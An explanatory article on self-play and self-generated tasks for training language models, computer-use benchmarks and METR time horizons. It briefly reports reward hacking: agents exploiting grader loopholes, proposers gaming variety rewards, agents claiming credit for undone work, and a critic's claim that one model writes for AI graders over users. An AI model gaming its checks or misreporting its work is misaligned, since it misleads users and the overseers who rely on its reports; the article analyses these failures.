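AlphaZero always had an opponent as strong as itself, so its practice got harder as it improved. Since 2025, researchers have tried to get the same effect in language models by having them write their own tasks.

### The proposer and the solver

These systems have two roles. A proposer writes tasks, and a solver attempts them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both roles to a single model, which practised on small Python programs. One round goes like this:

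1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input is [3, 1, 3].
2. **Check.** Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the software discards the task. Otherwise, Python's output, [1, 3], becomes the correct answer.
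3. **Solve.** The model gets part of the task and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.
4. **Reward.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses points for a wrong or badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts.
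5. **Train.** Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. But "zero" describes only this stage of training, because they started from Qwen and Llama models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

### Rewards for the right difficulty

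If the proposer earned more whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible tasks. Absolute Zero instead uses this rule:

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed

With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the share is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. A single success would earn 0.875, so the rule seems to favour tasks that are barely possible. But the solver will usually fail such a task all eight times, and then the proposer earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the proposer's average reward is

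(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest when p is about 26%.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained the proposer and the solver as two separate models that started as copies of each other. No program checks the answers. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, gives the proposer's reward as

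reward = 1 − 2 × |share of attempts that give the most common answer − 1/2|

The reward is 1 when exactly half of the attempts agree and 0 when they all do. So if the solver succeeds half the time and the correct answer is its most common one, the reward is at its maximum. But with 2 successes in 8 attempts, the reward also depends on how many of the wrong answers agree with each other.

| The solver's eight answers | Answer that R-Zero treats as correct | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
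|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 6 different wrong ones | Right | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 right, wrong ones split 3 and 3 | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 right, wrong ones split 4 and 2 | Wrong | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 right, 6 identical wrong ones | Wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 |

R-Zero pays the proposer most for the task with four identical wrong answers, and would then train the solver to give that wrong answer.

### What supplies the correct answers

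Python is the most dependable judge in any of these systems, and Absolute Zero produced large gains with it. The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for programming went from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of programming and mathematics tests. Its mathematics average alone rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. (Some of that could be better formatting of answers, which explained much of the early improvement in the small model that Du, Tang and colleagues studied.)

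Self-play came close to ordinary reinforcement learning without needing any human-written problems, but didn't reliably beat it. The best earlier model of this size, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems, scored 48.6, which is 1.8 points below Absolute Zero. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general version too, self-play raised its score to only about 46.8, so the human-written problems worked better. They also worked better for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 4.5 points from ordinary reinforcement learning and 3.2 from self-play.

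R-Zero's majority vote needs fewer resources and works for any question with a short answer, but it can pick the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests after three rounds. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. These gains are measured against the models before R-Zero training, so they don't show whether ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved as much.

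In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model plays zero-sum language games against itself, and the rules determine the winner. Of these methods, it is the closest to AlphaZero, because the winner is known with certainty and the opponent is equally strong. But the training is useful only if the skills the model learns carry over to other work.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to look things up. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps to answer, and an external search system supplies the documents. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards questions that need longer chains of searches. The search system can also supply facts that neither the proposer nor the solver has learned, which a Python interpreter can't do.

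### Environments that the model builds

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole practice environments as programs. A simple one might hide a five-letter word, allow six guesses and mark the letters after each guess. Others simulate a database and a set of tools, and require the solver to carry out several user requests.

For every environment, the proposer also writes a hint that gives the main idea but not the answer. The solver plays with and without the hint, and the proposer's reward is based on the difference between the solver's average scores. In one task, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it. The difference is zero for tasks that the solver always completes and for tasks that remain impossible with the hint.

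This gap makes up only 40% of the reward that Liu and colleagues used. The other 60% is given for environments that the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close to R-Zero's idea.

The researchers compared SPADE with ordinary reinforcement learning on two fixed sets of environments. The starting model wrote one set in advance, and people designed the other, called RLVE. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, after at most 400 training steps.

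| Starting model | Untrained | Fixed set written by the model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

This is better evidence for self-play than Absolute Zero's results, because every row compares methods on the same starting model. SPADE's lead over RLVE, the human-designed set, is 1.6 and 1.7 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the largest. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from tasks that adapt to them. But training on RLVE made the largest model worse at competition mathematics, from 61.5 to 56.9 on one test, which accounts for part of the wider gap.

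The largest model's gains were also uneven. It improved by an average of 13.2 points on the four groups of puzzles, which resemble the games it had practised on, and by 2.9 points on the other four tests. On tests of tool use, it also improved most on the tasks that were most like the environments it had built. Training on self-made tasks does help with other work, but much of the benefit is limited to tasks similar to those practised.

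### Learning from hints without a checker

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to train on tasks that no program can check, such as writing a short story, using a signal from the model itself. A proposer writes a question and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers the question without the hint. The software then measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the generator sees the hint:

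δ = average of (ln probability without the hint − ln probability with it), over the answer's tokens

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.3 with it, δ is ln 0.5 − ln 0.3, or about 0.51. A large δ means the hint would have led the generator to write something very different. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and for questions similar to others in the same batch. The generator then learns to prefer the answers it wrote with hints over those it wrote without them.

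For this second step, the software keeps only the half of the pairs with the lower δ, because very different answers can make training unstable. The generator therefore learns from hints with smaller effects, even though the proposer is trained to write hints with large ones.

However, a hint can change an answer without improving it. A confidently worded but false hint could produce a large δ, and nothing outside the two models would catch the error. *G-Zero* proves that the method works in a simplified setting, but only by assuming that the hinted answer is better in most of the pairs the filter keeps, which is uncertain.

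It reports gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME, or about one and a half of that year's 30 problems. The AIME gain is still the more interesting result because the problems have objective answers, whereas AlpacaEval relies on a language model to judge which response is better.

The gains below come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other.

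| System | What supplies the answer | Starting model | Training | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Over 200 steps | 10.2 points in programming and mathematics |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-8B-Base | 3 rounds | 3.8 points in general reasoning |
| SPADE | Environments the model writes | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 400 steps | 8.1 points over eight tests |
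| G-Zero | Effect of the model's own hints | Qwen and Llama models | Several rounds | 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, 5.2 on AIME |

### Self-play from random weights

All these systems start with a pretrained model. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026), both models instead started with random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, and neither trained on any human text.

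A generator writes short programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations of them. A learner practises predicting each byte of the programs' output from the bytes before it. For example, the program +[.++] sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Random tokens almost never form a sentence, but every possible string of these instructions runs without an error, so even a random generator produces something to learn from.

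The difficult part is deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues chose a reward that compares the direction in which a new sequence would move the learner's weights with the direction in which training has moved them since the halfway point of the run so far. They had first considered rewarding output that is hard to predict, but random bytes are the hardest output to predict and teach the learner nothing.

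Suppose, as a simplification, that the learner has two weights and training has recently moved them by (3, 1). If training on a sequence would change the weights by (2, 0), the reward for that sequence is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Random noise might change them by (1, −3), which gives a reward of 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. A sequence that the learner has already mastered would not change them, so its reward is also 0. (The real reward scales each weight separately and ignores the sign of the result.) The generator therefore gets the most reward for sequences that build on what the learner has recently been able to learn.

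By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci numbers and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million random programs. New learners also did better when they trained on programs from later versions of the generator, so its data were improving.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learners on real text, images, music, speech and DNA that they had never trained on. For each kind of data, the penalty for wrong predictions followed the formula

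penalty = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more self-play can't get below, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks. With α at 0.123, the figure for text, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the penalty above the floor.

| Data | α for self-play | α in other studies, for training on the data itself |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
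| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C programs | 0.116 | 0.17 |

Remarkably, practice on arbitrary programs improves predictions of English, and does so at a steady rate. But a similar α doesn't mean similar performance, because the floor is much higher for a model that has never seen the data. A learner with a million weights had a penalty of 5.34 bits per byte on web text, which is like choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes. Guessing among all 256 possible bytes would give a penalty of 8 bits. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating general patterns, such as copying and nesting, from facts about a particular world. A model trained only on its own programs can learn the patterns, but it can't learn facts such as that Paris is in France.

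The learners also picked up some in-context learning. Given enough examples in the context, they could reverse a string or look up a pair in a list almost perfectly, and they could work out that the task was to add two numbers.

The reward seems to matter less than the main comparison implies. The million-weight learner's penalty on text was 7.75 bits when random programs replaced the generator. It was 5.96 bits when Cowsik and colleagues kept the generator but shuffled the rewards among its programs, so about three quarters of the improvement from 7.75 to 5.34 remained. Some of that improvement may come from replaying and slightly altering old programs, which the random version didn't do.

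Cowsik and colleagues then trained a self-play model on real data. It needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish learning, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights, though by then the two predicted almost equally well. Those figures exclude the self-play, which could use up to 34 billion tokens. The method could be worthwhile if real data run out while computation stays plentiful. However, the largest of these models had fewer than 25 million weights, and nobody has shown that the method helps a model that has already read most of the web.

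### How the loops break down

Without an outside check, self-play can reinforce mistakes. Suppose R-Zero's solver gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. The vote among these attempts selects the wrong answer, and training then makes the solver give it more often. Once most attempts agree, the proposer gets less reward for such questions and shifts to others, which leaves the mistake in place.

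Using another model as a judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a written list of criteria, the range rose to 64% to 84%. A solver trained by a judge without such a list might mainly learn to write longer, more confident answers. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge as a third role alongside the other two. This could help the judge keep up with the solver, but it still provides no outside check on whether the answers are correct.

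Tasks can also become less varied, which resembles model collapse except that the model repeats its own questions instead of its own text. SPADE normally shows the proposer a new human-written document each time, such as a web page or part of a science textbook. When Liu and colleagues removed these documents, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 environments were as varied as 68 completely different ones with the documents and only 4 without them. The final average score fell from 58.3 to 53.5.

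A small amount of human material can therefore make a large difference. Yu and colleagues also found this in a test that involved no training. When they asked models to write 1,000 tasks without examples, the most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, contained the equivalent of 12 distinct kinds. Drawing on a pool of 175 example tasks raised this to 29. Rewarding the proposer for variety is less reliable. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivison in which proposers learned to exploit such rewards.

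Another problem is that the proposer has to keep adjusting the difficulty as the solver improves. Even in the full version of SPADE, the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the environments late in training. In the smaller models, the estimated benefit of the hints was below zero for long periods, so the hints sometimes misled the solver. Training on a fixed set of tasks written in advance by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, gave an average score of 53.0, compared with 58.3 for SPADE. But when Liu and colleagues kept the self-written tasks and removed both the proposer's training and its memory of past tasks, the score fell to 40.5, almost ten points below the untrained model.

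A suitable success rate doesn't make a task useful, either. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* points out that R-Zero's reward measures only how unsure the solver is. A model learning to use image tools could be unsure about many questions that don't require tools.

### How long the gains last

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. After that, they gained little or got worse. This fits the usual worry that self-play stops working after about three rounds. But no proposer wrote new tasks in this experiment, so it shows the drawbacks of learning from one's own labels more than a limit on self-play as a whole.

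Other runs have kept improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained a model that works with images and text. Its score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, at 56.6%. In Absolute Zero, the model with 3 billion weights levelled off on tasks like those it practised, while the ones with 7 and 14 billion were still improving after 200 steps. SPADE's full version performed best late in its 400 steps, but the versions without documents or memory peaked near step 111.

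None of these runs comes close to AlphaZero's. SPADE's settings for games allow at most 2,400 different environments and about 154,000 attempts without hints in 400 steps, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. The steady curves in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* look most like AlphaZero's, but they measure how well tiny models predict bytes, not how well a model solves problems.

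A longer run might work, since Liu and colleagues stopped training every version at 400 steps. But it might not, because a proposer, unlike AlphaZero, has to think of harder tasks and get their answers or checking programs right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposer can't build environments more complex than the underlying model can write. If training improves a model's ability to solve tasks faster than its ability to write them, the model will eventually run out of useful practice.

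### AI systems that help build their successors

"Self-improvement" can also mean that an AI does some of the research for the next model, such as writing training code, running experiments or proposing new algorithms. An example is Forethought's plan to have automated researchers invent a better learning algorithm.

In self-play, a model's practice changes its own weights while the training method stays the same. Liu and colleagues list the fixed training method as a limitation of SPADE, which can't alter its human-designed learning rule. In AI-assisted research, a model can help people build a different model while its own weights stay the same.

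A laboratory's figures for the share of its coding or research done by a model therefore measure how much work has passed from people to the model, and are not evidence that self-play works. The laboratory might be using that help to collect more human data, make its chips run faster, or train a larger model on ordinary text. Self-play also wouldn't need an AI that does research to succeed, since people designed AlphaZero's training.

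AI-assisted research and self-play could still be combined. Cowsik and colleagues chose their reward after trying several alternatives on small models, and an AI system could take over that kind of search. Finding a better reward would be a success for AI-assisted research. To find out whether self-play had improved too, someone would have to train a model with the new reward and compare it with one trained in the ordinary way.

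## Work that cannot be checked quickly or repeated cheaply

Reinforcement learning and self-play both require many attempts at a task and a way to find out which ones worked, and most paid work offers neither. For example, a lawyer argues a case once, and the verdict may come years after the decisions that led to it.

### Why repetition matters as well as checking

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. To improve a model's programming, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and test every result. But a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, even though it's easy to check whether an order went through, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

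DeepSeek's group-based training compares attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a single attempt. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but they need a great many similar tasks to separate good decisions from luck.

Suppose a new line of argument raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 1,600 cases argued each way. A developer can run that many attempts at one bug in parallel, but no law firm can argue the same case thousands of times.

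| Task | Is success quick to check? | Can many agents start from the same point? | Practice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Yes, if the project has good tests | Yes, each gets a copy of the project | Almost unlimited |
| Ordering a product online | Yes, from the order record | Only on a copy of the shop | Plenty, once someone builds the copy |
| Winning a court case | No, a verdict can take years and depends partly on the judge and the other side | No | Past cases, mock trials and smaller legal tasks |
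| Building a company | No, it takes years, and people may disagree about what counts as success | No, customers and competitors change | Case studies and business simulations |

Training models for the work in the last two rows is more feasible than it looks. Much legal work consists of smaller tasks that someone can grade, such as finding a fact in a pile of documents, and pretraining data includes text about thousands of past cases. Choosing a strategy is much harder to practise through graded tasks, because nobody knows how the case would have gone with a different one.

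People can't replay court cases either, but they still become good lawyers. Patel thinks models need so much repetition because they learn little from each attempt, so a model as sample-efficient as a person might not need it.

### How fast computer use is improving

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Patel made it his main example in June 2026 because it is easy to check, but models had improved at it more slowly than at programming. He acknowledged other possible causes of the slower progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the amount of context that video takes up.

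Models were already doing well on short tasks. The typical task in the original OSWorld benchmark takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a checked version of that benchmark. By August the best agent had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Longer tasks were much harder. OSWorld 2.0, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and looking up employee details in an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user.

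Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that full completion means passing all of them, while the partial score gives credit for each one passed. The table combines results from the paper, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and Steel.dev, a site that collects published scores.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
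| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |

The two entries for Opus 5 are 13 points apart on full completion, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why. XLANG Lab has also changed some tasks and grading since June. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but full completion has clearly risen a lot since Opus 4.8.

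Partial scores make agents look closer to finishing than they are. On the lower entry, Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks and averaged about 54% of the credit on the rest. If it had passed each checkpoint independently 68% of the time, it would have completed almost no tasks. Its failures must therefore cluster, probably because one early mistake causes several later steps to fail. A half-finished expense claim can still save an employee time, but only if they can tell which parts are right.

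*OSWorld 2.0* found that the agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, or skipped final checks, and rarely because they couldn't click a button or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. This suggests that task length was a bigger problem than lack of practice with particular websites.

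Long tasks are also expensive to practice on. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.5 at $25.50 per task and says it fully completed 13% of them. At that price, eight attempts at one task would cost about $200, with roughly a one-in-three chance that all eight would fail.

The progress since June makes computer use weaker evidence of a lasting barrier, but it doesn't refute Patel. He expected rapid improvement once models could build faithful copies of websites to practise on, and developers were already buying such copies. XLANG Lab built 31 websites for its benchmark, partly because real sites block bots. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on such copies.

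### Grading against written criteria

Where no program can judge the result, developers can have another model grade it against a list of criteria. XLANG Lab uses programs for most of its grading, but 11.5% of the total score comes from models' answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. The lab accepted a grading model's instructions only after the model could reliably tell correct results from similar-looking wrong ones.

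A judge can also grade intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges checked against 67,000 human annotations. Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it and 83.4% on OSWorld. If a developer used such judgments in training, each attempt would provide much more information than a single pass or fail.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, a benchmark whose judge inspects the agent's files, screenshots and logs as well as its final result. This makes it harder for an agent to get credit for work it only claims to have done.

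Such criteria can be strict in legal work. On the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark, a model has to find facts across several documents and meet every requirement in a detailed set of instructions. A material error, such as an invented citation, means a score of zero on the main measure. Even a perfect legal brief doesn't guarantee that the lawyer wins. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

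Criteria can also leave out something important. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. A grader that checks only the waypoints will pass a driving route through the same points. A loophole like this makes a test slightly inaccurate, but it does more harm in training, where the model gets thousands of chances to find and exploit it.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one critic's impression, and he doesn't show that training against AI graders caused the problem, though we would expect such training to produce it.

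### Simulated users and workplaces

A simulated workplace lets a developer repeat tasks that involve other people. In OSWorld 2.0, the agent can ask questions of a simulated user, which answers only from a fixed set of facts. Software also sends new emails and chat messages while the agent works. Every attempt can start from the same point, so a developer could compare an agent that asks a question with one that guesses.

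But the simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Real customers forget things, change their minds and get annoyed by too many questions. An agent that performs well with a simulated customer might therefore do badly with a real one.

Good tasks also take a lot of human work. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. The team also tried having a language model propose tasks, but many had unrealistic files, combined unrelated operations, or had loopholes. Even when a model can copy a website, people may still need to think of worthwhile things to do on it.

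### Whether skills transfer from mathematics and code

The laboratories hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach general skills, such as recovering from errors and keeping a long project on track. A model might then manage a company competently without having practised on one. Patel treats this as an open question.

The best 2026 evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. In November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked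 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that skill at code hasn't carried over fully, but they don't measure how much has. The same models might have done worse without their training in mathematics and code. Finding out would require training two otherwise identical models, one with mathematics and code and one without, and comparing them on other work. SPADE, the system that builds its own practice environments, came closer to such a test. Its largest model improved far more on puzzles like those it had practised on than on other tests.

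Robotics provides more encouraging evidence. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. That is impressive transfer if the description is accurate, but Anthropic is describing its own product, and "never explicitly trained" doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

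### A world too large to simulate

Sutton and Javed think that training in simulations is the wrong approach altogether. According to Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm that interviewed them, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore only an approximation, which the agent has to keep correcting. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

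An agent could practise in a simulated copy of an online shop until it never made a mistake, and still not know what to do when a real supplier goes bankrupt or a parcel arrives broken. Adding these events to the simulator would help, but other events it didn't include would keep happening. More practice makes an agent better at the simulation, but beyond some point may no longer make it better at the real job.

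This is a good argument against expecting any fixed model to be finished. It is a weaker argument against synthetic data, because an agent can learn the basics in a simulator and then correct them through real experience, as pilots do. This returns to the disagreement about continual learning, which is over whether a language model can make those corrections within its context or needs to update its weights.

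LeCun objects to what language models predict. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract state and predicts the next state instead of the next word or pixel. To predict what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table, it would need to represent the falling cup but could ignore the table's wood grain. MuZero's hidden states similarly left out irrelevant detail, but MuZero had game rewards to indicate what was relevant.

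LeCun also wants a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. With a good model of cause and effect, an agent could simulate several plans before choosing one, and so need fewer real attempts. Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version of this design from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. But so far this kind of planning has worked only on fairly short and specific tasks.

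Nobody has yet shown that either alternative can do the long professional work that language models don't do well. Fable 5.2's results with robots also weaken LeCun's case somewhat, because a language model did well in an area where his approach should have an advantage.

### Weaknesses that newer models have overcome

The usual reply to all these objections is that language models keep getting past supposed limits. In July 2026, people still commonly cited spatial reasoning as a major weakness. Models did not reach 85% on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, most of which people find easy, until December 2024, and they still did badly on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 made the example largely outdated.

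The video game Pokémon Red was another common example. GPT-5 won its battles by training one very strong creature instead of a balanced team. Expert players who race to finish the game do the same because it works, though some people took GPT-5's approach as a sign of limited strategic thinking. By one informal account, Claude Fable has since finished the game in not much more time than an average person takes. Competitive matches against people would be a better test, because one strong creature isn't enough to win them.

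Both examples are games that a model can replay any number of times, so they don't contradict Patel, but they show that a weakness can disappear within months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) adds examples from longer technical work, including three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours. These tasks are much harder than Pokémon, but checking whether a device works or a proof is valid is still fairly easy.

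METR also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

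METR warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't properly examine the estimate because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Time horizons and reliability

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon requires an 80% success rate, so it is shorter.

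METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In mid-2026, METR's chart put Claude Mythos at about 17 hours for 50% and about 3 hours for 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives a success rate of about 99% for tasks that take a person four minutes. A model with even odds on two days' work may therefore be almost fully reliable only on jobs that take a few minutes.

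How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to check the result. If a program can test it, a developer can run the model several times and keep an attempt that passes. But a 50% success rate may save little time for a lawyer who has to read every draft closely.

Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

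The original tasks have also become too easy for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable, because too few are long enough to show where a model starts to fail. Timing people on month-long tasks would be slow and expensive. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, according to Newsroom America.

### Research and office work

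Longer test tasks won't settle whether the horizons apply to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons don't apply. He uses OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI, which show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than METR's chart does. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

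Naam's explanation is that test designers leave out messier tasks because they need ones that a program can mark as right or wrong. This is plausible and agrees with METR's own warning. However, people may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would make its progress look slower than it was. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

Scores on simulated professional work are also still low. The best pass rates on Snorkel AI's leaderboards are 46.0% for legal work, 25.1% for finance and 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and pass mark, so these numbers don't show which profession is hardest to automate.

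OpenAI reports a direct measure of consistency on a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would mean 91% accuracy on a single attempt, and someone would still need to check the work.
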